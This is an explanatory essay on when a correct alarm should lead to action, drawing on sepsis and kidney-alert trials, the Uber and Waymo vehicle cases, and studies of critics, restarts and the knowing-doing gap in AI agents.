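The largest randomised trial tested a simpler kind of alert. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, studied 60,055 admissions in five Saudi hospitals. Their alert appeared when a patient had two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. The alert detected deterioration that had already started rather than forecasting it.

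All the wards began with the alerts hidden, and the researchers then made them visible to one group of wards at a time, in random order. Within 90 days, 3.2% of patients had died in hospital with visible alerts and 3.1% without. But after adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%).

The two results differ because the months with visible alerts came later in a trial that ran from October 2019 to July 2021. Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, notes that 11.8% of patients in the alert group had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, but the whole benefit depends on that adjustment being right, in a period when hospitals were changing quickly. Patients in the alert group were also more likely to start kidney replacement therapy and to catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection linked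 to antibiotics.

The alerts changed what staff did, but not by much. After an alert, 14% of patients had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10% of similar patients whose alert stayed hidden. For intravenous fluids, the figures were 14% and 7%.

*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven randomised trials with 3,409 patients in total. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alert system, but the 95% interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients got antibiotics only about five minutes sooner in the four trials that measured this. If the alerts saved lives in these trials, faster antibiotics were probably not the main reason.

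Two of the trials described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* suggest that the delays around a model can matter more than its accuracy. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert with an AUROC of 0.93 cut the median time between arrival and antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46. Staff were already quick, so even a perfect model could have saved little time.

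An American emergency department cut the same delay from 3.0 hours to 2.3 using Epic's model before version 2 existed. The model's alert also went to a pharmacist, who could start preparing the drugs. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for other patients. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that the difference in hospital deaths was not statistically significant. The trial did not test the pharmacist's alert separately, but a weak predictor can evidently be useful when it shortens a slow step.

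### Waiting for certainty or acting early

Evidence usually accumulates as a problem develops. A patient developing sepsis may have a fever first, then become drowsy, and only later have low blood pressure. An alert at the first sign leaves more time but is more often wrong.

The cost-loss rule extends to this choice. Suppose that treatment costs C and averts a loss L if it starts now, and that a test would settle the diagnosis but delay treatment. The delay reduces the benefit of treatment by a fraction d. Treating at once wastes C on patients who are not ill, which costs (1 − p) × C on average. Waiting costs p × d × L, because the patients who are ill get treatment that works less well. Waiting is therefore better when

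p × d × L < (1 − p) × C.

With C = 10 and L = 100, waiting for the test is worthwhile at a 10% risk if the delay destroys less than 90% of the benefit. The limit falls to 23% at a 30% risk and to 7% at a 60% risk. These limits apply to a test that is free and always right. A poor test would make waiting less attractive.

Doctors' guidelines for sepsis follow much the same logic. As Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mortality and Antibiotic Timing in Deep Learning-Derived Surviving Sepsis Campaign Risk Groups*, the 2021 guidelines recommend antibiotics within an hour if sepsis is probable or if shock, a collapse in blood pressure, is possible. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, doctors have up to three hours to investigate. A probable diagnosis corresponds to a high p in the formula, and shock to a high d.

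At clinicians' request, the designers of TREWS delayed its alert until a patient showed some sign of organ damage. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed, a high share for such a system, though some of those patients could have had an earlier warning. With Epic's version 2, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours.

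A cheaper action can often keep both options open. The council could call in its drivers at 10 p.m. and send them home at midnight if the forecast improves. It would sometimes pay drivers it didn't need, but it would shorten the execution step on the nights when it did need them.

### The Uber crash and the Waymo school-bus cases

In vehicles, the same choice has to be made within seconds. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

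| Seconds before impact | State of the driving system |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the path, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the path, and a one-second delay begins |
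| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would stop it in about 28 metres, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. The first detection therefore left about four seconds before the car had to start braking.

The system's unstable classification used up all the available time. Whenever the label changed, the system predicted the object's path without using its earlier movements, so it did not detect that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

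By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time. Immediate hard braking would still have cut its speed to below 20 miles per hour, but it hit her at 39. Uber had built in the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually.

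The system's judgement failed first, and then its action did. Removing the delay would have made the crash less severe, but the system could have avoided the crash only by recognising the danger sooner or slowing down while it was unsure what the object was. Its backup was a human operator, who was looking at her phone. The safety board named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

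Waymo's driverless taxis have made a different timing error around school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the signals end. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles that December.

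A car that stops has at least detected an obstacle, but we cannot tell from the stop whether it then missed the signals or recognised them and set off too early. Better detection would fix only the first fault. To fix the second, engineers would have to change the rule for when the car may move again.

### Old judgements and responses that last too long

A judgement can be correct when a system makes it and wrong by the time someone acts on it. If a congested port has a 10% chance of clearing each day, the chance that the congestion lasts another week is 48% (0.9⁷). An AI agent that reads a report on Monday and books freight a week later may be acting on a false belief, even if it quotes the report accurately.

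The obvious protection is to record when each judgement was made and recheck it before any step that is hard to undo. The code around Raven-Agent does part of this by rejecting orders based on old data. Measures against alert fatigue can instead leave an outdated judgement in force. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silences further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. It greatly reduced the number of alerts, but if a nurse correctly dismisses the first one and the patient gets worse three hours later, the system sends no new alert for another five hours.

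A response can also continue after the problem has ended. In *STOCKTAKE*, an agent kept paying for surplus stock after the canal had reopened. Decision rules usually specify when to start a response but often omit when to stop. The cost-loss rule applies to stopping as well, since each further day of a response is worth its cost only if the remaining risk is high enough.

Using the same threshold for starting and stopping causes trouble when forecasts fluctuate. If the council acts above a 10% chance of ice, and the forecast moves between 9% and 11% all evening, the council will keep calling its drivers in and sending them home. Engineers often deal with this by setting the stopping threshold lower, say at 5%. A wider gap makes the response steadier, but also makes it continue longer after the danger has passed. Another method is to give each response an expiry date. For example, a hospital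 can require that a course of antibiotics end after two days unless a doctor renews it.

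## Deciding whether a correct alarm should trigger an intervention

A correct, timely alarm can prompt an action that does no good. Even when a loss is certain and the prediction cannot be improved, the cost-loss rule favours acting only if the action prevents more than a fraction C/L of such losses.

### Kidney alerts that were almost never wrong

Hospital alerts for acute kidney injury come close to this case. Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. About 15% of hospital patients develop it, and they are nearly ten times as likely to die in hospital as other patients. It has no symptoms of its own, and doctors record it in fewer than half of the patients who have it.

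The alerts use fixed rules rather than learned models. An alert appears when a patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, rises by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reaches 1.5 times its lowest level of the past week. Doctors define acute kidney injury by the same rise, so the alert is rarely wrong unless the laboratory measured creatinine incorrectly.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested such an alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. A laboratory error caused only 11 of them to meet the definition of acute kidney injury. The record system randomly assigned each patient to alerts or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record. It linked to a set of low-risk tests but gave no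 advice about the particular patient. In the usual-care group, the system logged the alerts without showing them.

The alerts changed clinicians' behaviour slightly. Within a day, 38.4% of patients in the alert group had an order for a fluid drip, compared with 34.8% in the usual-care group. Over the whole hospital stay, clinicians recorded the condition for 70% of the alert group and 63% of the usual-care group. But the alert group did no better, as 21.3% of them had died, started dialysis or progressed to a more severe stage within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of the usual-care group. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

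At the two non-teaching hospitals, which treated 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of the usual-care group (59 deaths versus 33). At the four teaching hospitals, the risk of death was 11% lower with alerts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Wilson and colleagues tried to find out why. They suspected that extra fluids had overloaded some patients, but accounting for fluids did not change the result. Neither did accounting for the drugs patients received, the type of clinician who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts. The remaining explanations are harder to test. The alerts may have distracted clinicians from more important care, or led them to do something unnecessary, perhaps because they feared a lawsuit. Large teaching hospitals may also have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that catch the resulting mistakes.

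Chance may also explain part of the result. The researchers had planned to compare the hospitals, but grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the relative risk of death at the non-teaching hospitals from 1.82 to 1.58. However, the death rate in the usual-care group there matched the hospitals' rate from before the trial, so the result was not due to an unusually low death rate in that group. Wilson and colleagues present the finding as a hypothesis for further research and warn against blaming the hospitals' non-teaching status.

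### Thirteen studies of kidney alerts

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients, including this trial. These are the main results, where a relative risk below 1 means that the outcome was less common with alerts:

| Outcome | Relative risk with alerts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.96 | 0.89 to 1.03 |
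| Progression to a more severe stage | 0.91 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Dialysis | 1.16 | 1.05 to 1.28 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that alerts are unlikely to reduce deaths by as much as 10%. They say the result for progression may be premature, because it comes from only five studies, two of them not randomised. The increase in dialysis doesn't necessarily mean that patients were sicker, because patients in the alert groups saw kidney specialists more often, and the specialists may have started dialysis earlier.

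Alerts may work better when they tell clinicians what to do. In studies that combined alerts with advice on care, patients were 15% less likely to progress, although this comparison also relies partly on non-randomised studies. Wilson's group later trialled alerts for patients with acute kidney injury who were taking drugs that can harm the kidneys. According to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022), clinicians stopped more of these drugs, and one subgroup of patients did better.

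### Interrupting agents that seem about to fail

Developers of AI agents face a similar choice when they add a critic, a second model that monitors an agent and predicts whether the agent will fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicted failure on unseen tasks with an AUROC of 0.94.

The researchers tried two ways of intervening when the critic's predicted chance of failure passed a threshold, usually 60%. In *rollback*, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In *append*, the system left the action in place but sent the agent a message warning it of likely failure and asking it to reconsider. The system could intervene up to three times per task. They tested each method with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones, which made four settings.

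The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed alone and, after the arrow, with the critic in whichever setting worked best:

| Agent | Questions that need several facts (HotPotQA) | Assistant tasks (GAIA) | Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

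Even in the best settings, the effect ranged from a loss of 30 percentage points to a gain of 2.8. The worst setting lost 34.5 points.

Most of the harm came from interrupting agents that already had the right answer. One question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. Qwen had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic interrupted at the first step and Qwen started a search. The search set off another alarm, and Qwen ran out of steps before answering. MiniMax left 3.3% of the questions unanswered when working alone and 46.1% with the critic.

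Vasudev and colleagues conclude that a critic's accuracy matters less than how well the agent copes with interruptions. But false alarms, which can be common even when AUROC is high, also seem from their data to have been a large part of the problem. On one run through the 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen alone failed on 42, but the critic intervened three times on each of 78, so at least 36 of those were questions Qwen would have got right. They also estimate that a perfect critic, intervening only when Qwen was going to fail, would have raised its success rate from 57.0% to 64.7%. Better alarms could therefore have turned a loss into a modest gain.

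### When rescues outweigh spoiled successes

An intervention can rescue runs that would have failed and spoil runs that would have succeeded. Suppose that an agent alone fails on a share p of its tasks, and that the intervention rescues a share r of these failures and spoils a share d of the successes. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d.

The intervention helps when this is greater than 0. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × (r + d) > d, or

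p > d/(r + d).

This is the abstention rule's threshold, k/(1 + k), where k = d/r. If an intervention turns successes into failures at three times the rate at which it turns failures into successes, k is 3, and the intervention helps only when the agent fails on more than 75% of its tasks.

In a pilot with Qwen on 50 household tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that the intervention rescues 12% of failures (r) and spoils 56% of successes (d). At those rates, it helps only if the agent would otherwise fail on more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of tasks. The agent failed on about 89%, so the intervention should help. Out of 100 tasks, it would rescue 10.7 of the 89 failures and spoil 6.2 of the 11 successes, for a gain of about 4.5 percentage points.

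The pilot showed a gain of up to 4.7 points, but this does not confirm the formula, which only restates the counts used to calculate r and d. The full set of 202 tasks is a fairer test, and there Qwen gained between 1.1 and 2.8 points. The intervention still helped, but by less than the pilot suggested.

If the failure rate were 43% and the other rates stayed the same, the intervention would rescue 5.2 of every 43 failures and spoil 31.9 of every 57 successes. The success rate would fall by almost 27 percentage points.

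Qwen failed on 43% of the HotPotQA questions but lost only 2 to 7 points, because r and d were different from their values on household tasks. On one run through the questions, the critic rescued 7 of 42 failures and spoiled 11 of 58 successes, so r was 17% and d was 19%. This put the threshold at 53%, still above the failure rate. Developers who had piloted the critic on household tasks would have been right not to use it for these questions, but they would have greatly overestimated the harm. Developers need to estimate r and d separately for each agent and each kind of task.

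### Why a good failure predictor may not know when to retry

Restarting a coding agent that seems to be failing is common, but it helps only if the new attempt is more likely to succeed than the current one. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) points out that an agent may fail because the task is too hard, because the model is too weak, or because that particular attempt went wrong. Retrying with the same model makes sense only in the last case.

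A predictor can have a high AUROC without recognising bad attempts. Suppose an agent solves 90% of 50 easy tasks and 10% of 50 hard ones. A score that shows only which tasks are hard has an AUROC of 0.90. If the developer restarts the agent on every hard task, 45 of the 50 original attempts would have failed, and restarting turns a tenth of them, or 4.5, into successes. The other 5 would have succeeded, and restarting turns nine-tenths of them, also 4.5, into failures. The success rate stays the same, and the work done before the restart is wasted. A retry would usually fix the 5 failures on easy tasks, but the score flags none of them.

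Real predictors seem to behave much like this. Shi and Assunção studied seven models on 500 software problems and scored each problem's difficulty by the share of 16 other models that had failed on it. This score predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.92, although it used no information from the agent's work. Predictors based on the first 20 steps of that work reached only about 0.62, and adding them to the difficulty score and the model's general ability did not measurably improve prediction. An AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one, and 99.66% of these pairs came from different problems, so it mainly measured how well a predictor could tell hard problems from easy ones.

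Most of the predictors in this study were simple models based on word counts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) tested more advanced ones, including published monitors, on data where the same model had attempted the same task several times. Among attempts at the same task, early predictions had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. For weaker models, the AUROC rose to about 0.65 after 20 turns, but by then much of the money has been spent.

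They also simulated stopping unpromising runs to save money for other tasks. This helped only when AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93 among attempts at the same task. The critic's AUROC of 0.94 in *The Intervention Paradox* does not show that it meets this standard, because that figure pools different tasks and may partly reflect differences in their difficulty.

### Two responses to the same alarms

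In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of action matters. They trained a monitor to stop a coding agent, Qwen3.6-27B, when it seemed likely to fail. In one response to an alarm, the agent restarted from scratch. In the other, it started a fresh conversation but could inspect the earlier attempt's code changes and choose whether to apply them.

Their percentages imply the following counts for 500 test runs. The monitor stopped 194 of them, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded:

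| Response to the alarm | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Change in success rate | Share of alarms that must be correct to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | +0.2 points | 58% |
| Start again with the earlier changes available | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | +5.2 points | 23% |

The last column applies the same condition to the stopped runs only. About 59% of the alarms were correct, which is barely enough to justify starting from scratch but easily enough when the agent can reuse its earlier work. Reusing that work led to more successes but increased total compute by 44%, compared with 18% for starting from scratch.

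Wang and colleagues also tested a critic that gave the agent written advice instead of restarting it. The advice raised a weaker agent's success rate by 4.2 points but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2.

Each restarted agent in this experiment got a fresh budget. Restarting looks worse when both attempts share one budget. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents to simulate restarts from scratch under a shared budget. Letting the first attempt continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting in 216 of 224 combinations of agent, budget and alarm threshold.

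In one of those comparisons, restarting the runs that the predictor rated worst solved 20.7% of the tasks, 2.0 percentage points more than restarting the same number at random. Leaving every run alone solved 28.7%. A developer who compared only the two ways of restarting would mistakenly think that the predictor was useful.

Restarting from scratch can work better if the first attempt is abandoned at the right time. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates that abandoning failing runs at a well-chosen step and restarting with the remaining budget would raise expected success from 44% to 57%. This estimate assumes that only failing runs are restarted. Restarting where a language model judged that the run had gone wrong lowered expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points, including 7 for GPT-6 Astra. The models often chose too late a point in the failed runs,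 and the newest ones also reported errors in most of the successful runs.

### Testing an intervention before release

A sensible first test is to run the alarm silently, recording when it would sound without anyone acting on it. This shows how often the alarm would sound, how many alarms would be correct and, as with sepsis alerts, how much warning they would give. For an agent, developers should run each task several times to check whether the alarm distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same task. They should also compare the alarm with a simple score of task difficulty. An alarm that does no better than that score may still help decide which tasks to attempt, but it gives little reason to interrupt a run.

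Running the alarm silently cannot show whether acting on it helps, so the next step is a small pilot to estimate r and d. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention, and using the intervention only if the failure rate exceeds d/(r + d) by a safety margin.

The household pilot is too small to estimate d precisely. Its percentages match 150 runs in which the agent alone succeeded 16 times and the critic spoiled 9 of those successes, so the true d could plausibly be anywhere between 33% and 77%. If r is 12%, the threshold is then between 73% and 87%, and the top of that range is close to the failure rate of 89%.

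Some of the rescues and spoiled successes may also be due to chance, because an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next without any intervention. Running the agent twice without the critic shows how often this happens.

The pilot is also the time to compare ways of intervening. On HotPotQA, all the harm came from alarms in the first two steps, so Vasudev and colleagues suggest ignoring alarms that early. But on household tasks, unrestricted interventions helped, while those restricted to later steps gained nothing. Another option is to let the agent finish two attempts and pick the better one. Always picking correctly would have raised Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA by 11 points, compared with 7.7 for perfectly targeted interruptions. Real systems would gain less, because they would sometimes pick the worse attempt.

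Doctors cannot measure r and d this way, because they never see the same patient both with and without the alert. They can only compare groups of patients, so they need a randomised rollout. A randomised rollout is also useful for agents, since real users' tasks may differ from those in the pilot.

Non-randomised comparisons can be misleading. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a trial report, notes that seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts found benefits for patients, but that the three earlier randomised trials were less encouraging and suggested harm in some groups.

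The rollout should measure the outcome people care about. Wilson and colleagues' alert was a success if judged only by how often clinicians recorded kidney injury. For an agent, the outcome should include the tasks completed and the total cost of all attempts, even abandoned ones.

Finding an effect on outcomes may take thousands of cases. Wilson and colleagues expected 24.5% of patients to die, need dialysis or get worse, and decided that an interruptive alert would be justified if it cut that share to 19.6%. They needed about 2,500 patients in each group to detect such a change reliably. They enrolled about 20% more because clinicians might learn from the alerts and change how they treated patients in the usual-care group. Randomising clinicians or wards instead of patients reduces this problem.

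A rollout also needs a plan for spotting harm at individual sites. An independent board reviewed safety during the kidney trial but did not break its analyses down by hospital. In the combined figures, 8.9% of patients died in each group, which hid the difference at the non-teaching hospitals.

Data from a randomised trial can also help decide who should get an alert. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes an earlier trial of kidney alerts with 2,393 patients, which found no overall benefit. Researchers later used its data to estimate which patients might gain most from an alert, rather than which were at highest risk. The patients estimated to gain most were those whose kidney injury was likely to develop more slowly, including older people, women and those with lower creatinine to begin with. A hospital that sent alerts only for these patients would need a new trial to find out whether they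 benefit.

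## Agents that reason correctly and then act otherwise

A single AI agent can write down the right conclusion and then do something that doesn't follow from it. The agents in *STOCKTAKE*, for instance, often named a disruption correctly in the same week they placed a bad order.

There are three main explanations for why agents reason correctly and then act otherwise. The correct information inside the model may have too little influence on its choice. The written reasoning may be a by-product that never guided the choice. Or the model may usually act on its conclusions but make small mistakes that add up over a long task.

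### Pressing the familiar button

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between buttons with different, unknown average payouts. A player who always presses the best button so far may never find a better one, but continuing to experiment wastes presses on bad ones.

A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which gives each button the score

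average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The player presses the button with the highest score. The second term is large for buttons with few presses and infinite for buttons with none, so the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

Schmied and colleagues told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. They counted a rationale as correct if it identified the highest-scoring button, even if the numbers were slightly off. 87% of the rationales were correct (the paper's appendix gives 89%). But with a correct rationale, the model pressed the highest-scoring button only 21% of the time. It took the greedy action, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, 58% of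 the time. Elsewhere they put the greedy share at 64%, perhaps because one figure covers all decisions and the other only those with a correct rationale.

The greedy action can differ from the right one only while some button is still untried, so every greedy mistake was a failure to try a new button. This also makes the rationale test fairly easy, because while a button is untried, the model only has to write that the button's score is infinite.

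In one published response, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and every other button infinity, noting that it would explore those later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. The action matched the written conclusion, but the conclusion contradicted the scores. Under the test's criteria, this rationale still counts as correct. One example is not enough to tell how often this happened, but it is safer to read the 87% as the share of correct calculations than as the share of correct decisions.

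The model could make good use of information it already had. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it nearly matched the UCB rule.

Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning, with the payouts as the reward. Both then earned more. With ten buttons, the share that the smallest model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised that share from 50% to 70%. They conclude that training narrows the knowing–doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. The smaller models explored better and earned higher payouts, while the mismatch between scores and actions was measured in the 27-billion-parameter model, which did not receive this training.

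Models trained to copy the UCB rule's play did about as well as the rule itself, whether or not the examples included written reasoning. A model can therefore learn to act well in a game this simple without writing out its reasoning.

### What a probe can show

Researchers can also look for a model's conclusions inside the model. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents each word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers record these numbers for many prompts where they know some fact, such as which card an opponent holds. They then fit a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts the fact from the numbers. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the numbers. Researchers leave the model unchanged and test the probe on new prompts.

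A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it, so the model can still answer wrongly. The probe also has an advantage over the model, because researchers fit it to hundreds or thousands of examples labelled with the right answers.

Two checks help researchers interpret a probe. First, they can fit the same kind of formula to the raw facts in the prompt. If that works equally well, the probe may be doing the calculation itself. Second, they can add the probe's pattern to the model's internal numbers, a method called steering that Kumaran and colleagues used on confidence. If the action changes, the pattern can influence the choice. If it doesn't, the model may not be using the information, or it may be using a more complicated version that the probe missed.

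### Strategic games without time to think

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) probed three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters while they played three kinds of game. In the simplest, the model and an opponent each choose A or B over many rounds. The model sees the payoffs and all past moves, and has to infer how often the opponent chooses A. The other two are a form of poker and a party game with a hidden impostor.

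For four of the five hidden facts, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers to direct questions. The exception was a secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe. The researchers also fitted a formula to the raw information in the prompt. It nearly matched the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose A, which takes little more than counting, but it did little better than chance on two facts that are harder to work out. The models had apparently done some of the reasoning needed to work out those two facts.

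The researchers then calculated what a player would earn by always choosing the best action given the probe's estimate. In the two-action games, this player would have earned more than the model in about 95% of cases. That figure is a poor guide to the size of the loss, because the comparison uses the probabilities that the model gave to each action, so even a model that gave 90% to the better action would earn slightly less than this player. Average payoffs are more informative. On a scale from 0% for random choice to 100% for perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy, Llama 3.1 70B reached 34%. Acting on the probe's estimate would have brought it to about 97%.

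Some of this shortfall is unrelated to beliefs about the opponent. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, so if each was drawn independently, one action is better whatever the opponent does in about half of the games. In Sobotka and colleagues' example prompt, B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and A yields 4.2 or 4.4, so a model that chooses A has failed to compare the payoffs. The models were also biased towards the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the better action, but were much less decisive when B was better. This bias persisted even when B was listed first.

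Steering the models' internal estimates towards a different opponent strategy had a weak effect. It moved their play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For one model playing poker, it did no better than chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' play much more, but did not reliably raise their payoffs.

Sobotka and colleagues accept that the models may choose moves using more internal information than the probe reads. They reply that accurate information was available when the model chose, and that the model played worse than that information allowed. Their argument is convincing, but it only covers decisions made without reasoning first, because the prompts told the models to answer with their move and nothing else. A model that could reason first might use the information better.

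### Deciding whether to use a calculator

Agents have to decide whether to answer directly or use a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines the need for a tool separately for each model. A model counted as needing the tool for a question unless it answered correctly in all ten attempts without it.

Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters received 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. The models used a tool they didn't need, or went without one they needed, on 27% to 54% of the arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38% of the problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to use it when needed on 39%. Unnecessary use is the less serious error because a calculation takes very little compute, so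 by the cost-loss rule a model should use the calculator even when its risk of error is small.

The researchers fitted one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would use it. In most of the mismatches they traced, the first probe was right and the model acted against it. They then let the first probe decide, by forcing the model to use the tool when the probe predicted a need and blocking it otherwise. The last column below shows what their counts imply for a much simpler rule, which is never to use the tool:

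| Model and task | Mismatches, model decides | Mismatches, probe decides | Mismatches, tool never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 42% | 9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 30% | 20% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 38% | 15% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 29% | 16% | 28% |

Most of Qwen3-8B's improvement on arithmetic could have come from taking the calculator away. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are better evidence of a knowing–doing gap, because the probe roughly halved the mismatches and the simple rule did not help. Even there, the probe may have detected the length of a sum rather than anything like the model's belief about its own ability. Cheng and colleagues suggest that difficulty is easier to detect in arithmetic because it is visible in the expression.

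In another test, the models first had to say whether they needed the tool. Their answers were only weakly related to their actual need, but the models mostly acted on those answers. On arithmetic, they acted against their own answer in 2% to 20% of cases. Asking the question changed whether they used the calculator on 18% to 49% of the problems. The models' written answers therefore strongly affected their actions, even though the answers were often wrong.

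### Walking into a wall

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how gpt-oss-20b, which could reason before each move, navigated a small grid with walls. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it saw the complete map at every step. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

In three decisions that the researchers examined closely, the model tried to walk into a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked about the same map. Three cases are weak evidence, and the researchers asked about the wall in a separate query. That question may have led the model to check something it had not considered when it chose its move.

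For the main analysis, they used probes to estimate where the model thought it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief–action gap is the value lost by making the chosen move instead of the best one, given those estimates. It averaged 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The probes became less accurate, identifying the model's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. Reasoning seems to have made the model's moves more consistent with its decoded beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate. The measure is rough, because the inferred values predicted only 29% of moves made without reasoning and 45% of those made after it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions.

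The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning affected the move. They interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, which means much of the remaining text did not alter the decision. But the reasoning could still change the move. When the researchers combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that had originally followed the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on that map.

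The researchers could often change the model's preference by adding a single sentence saying that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 63% of the time if that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only about 10% of cases.

Changing the model's internal numbers worked much less well. Steering the model towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random change of equal size. Replacing all the numbers for the last dozen or so tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked in at most 21% of cases. These edits covered only a short stretch of the reasoning, so the information that determined the move may have been elsewhere.

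### Small errors over a long task

An agent can also fail because it makes a rare mistake somewhere in a long task. If it gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. This falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 690. This improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show in a test of single steps, but it makes the error-free run ten times as long.

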